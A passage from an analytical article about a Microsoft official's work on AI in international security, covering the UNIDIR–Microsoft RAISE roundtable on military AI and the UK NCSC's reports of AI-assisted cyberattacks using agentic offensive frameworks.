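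In her interviews, Ciglic discusses AI as a tool that states and criminals use, or as a subject for diplomats to discuss. This is mostly a different subject from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. She has made no known public statement on alignment or on people losing control of AI.

### The roundtable on military AI

Those discussions take place mainly in the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), a forum on AI in security and defence that UNIDIR and Microsoft launched in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. Most people at the first meeting came from industry and research, with a few government representatives, according to UNIDIR's *governance of artificial intelligence in the military domain*. They settled on six themes for later work: destabilisation, trust-building, data practices, the human element, managing systems over their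 whole life cycle, and a better knowledge base.

Some of these names are vague, but the talks under them are more specific. At the first RAISE conference, in March 2025, the sessions on the human element included one on what people are supposed to contribute when an AI-enabled weapon is in use, and those on destabilisation included one on autonomous drones in cities, according to the agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025). Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the ICRC, explained life-cycle management at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, transcribed in IGF's *Responsible AI in Security Governance, Risks and Innovation* (2025). If developers train a system for processing refugees on one population and an agency then uses it on another, it may work well for the first group and fail catastrophically for the second. Drew argued that rules have to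 apply at every stage, because rules added at the end can't repair a mistake that began with the choice of data and that testers missed by using the wrong setting.

RAISE brings together an unusual mix of people. UNIDIR's *RAISE* names 26 members and notes that others prefer not to be listed. They include researchers at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Tsinghua University, as well as Americans, an Indian and a Pakistani think tank, and officials from the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the 2018 critique of Microsoft as a norm entrepreneur, is also a member. Microsoft has the kind of seat in RAISE that states keep refusing it in the UN talks on cyber norms. This is probably because RAISE doesn't negotiate anything, and governments don't have to accept what comes out of its policy briefs and conferences.

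Jingjie He, the member from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the same IGF session that such forums let people share knowledge away from geopolitical tensions. She also said RAISE has trouble with funding. UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions, and Microsoft co-sponsored the roundtable's 2026 conference, according to UNIDIR (2026). UNIDIR calls RAISE "neutral, trusted and independent", and its membership partly supports that description. But a forum on rules for AI that relies on an AI company for support would have an obvious problem recommending something the company dislikes.

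Ciglic is one of two Microsoft employees on the list. UNIDIR says that taking part does not imply a specific position on security and defence, so her membership is not evidence of her views on, for example, autonomous weapons. In her one published comment on RAISE, from the joint interview, she says it should turn high-level debates into practical guidance and safeguards that governments and companies can use.

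The other employee is Michael Karimian, a director on the Digital Diplomacy team whose work includes AI security, according to *Mr Michael Karimian*, a speaker biography from Singapore International Cyber Week. Karimian seems to do most of the public work on RAISE. He spoke for Microsoft at the March 2025 conference and at the IGF session, where he argued that companies are often the first to see the risks of AI because they build and run it. He spoke again at the second conference, on 18–19 June 2026, on a panel with the defence companies Helsing and Kongsberg about how international norms reach industry. The programme in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) does not list Ciglic as a speaker, though she may have attended.

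The day before that conference, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security to bring together all its AI work, including RAISE. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli, who runs its technology programme, said the centre would work more closely with industry and study agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks largely on their own.

### AI and state hackers

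Ciglic's most substantial public statement on AI is part of one answer in the April 2026 interview. Asked which state's cyber programme had changed most surprisingly, she described three changes common to many of them. Governments now treat cyber operations as a core instrument of power, alongside armies and economic pressure. They coordinate these operations with physical attacks, as in Ukraine and the Middle East, more to prepare the ground or disrupt supplies than to win anything outright. Automation and AI have also made cyber operations faster. States and aligned groups use these tools to scout networks, exploit flaws and run influence campaigns more persistently than before. She said this "has lowered the barrier to sustained activity" and put more pressure on defenders. She cited "multiple assessments" for this but did not name any.

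Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided better evidence in the autumn. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software companies were already repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, partly because AI had made flaws easier to find, but officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

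The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through an attack. Security testers originally built such tools to probe their clients' defences. The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than unaided human attackers, learn immediately from failed attempts, and cost little to run, especially with cheap open models. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

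This supports what Ciglic said about speed and persistence, and she was speaking at least four months before the rise that the NCSC describes. It gives less support to what she said about states. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, but the NCSC's findings concern attackers in general, and the advantages it lists probably matter more to criminals. Large intelligence services already had the staff to keep an operation going for months. If AI has made sustained activity easier, the main beneficiaries may be groups that couldn't manage it before, such as small gangs.

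The NCSC was also more reassuring than Ciglic about defence. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. In April, Ciglic had warned that defenders coordinate slowly while their adversaries "move at machine speed", and she proposed permanent links between governments and companies. The two remedies are compatible, but the NCSC's is more useful for most organisations because they can fix a forgotten password or an unprotected connection themselves.

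Her concern about states may still prove the more important one. The current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that this may change if later versions prioritize stealth. Spy services have a stronger reason than ransomware gangs to build a quiet version, because a gang eventually has to announce itself to get paid.
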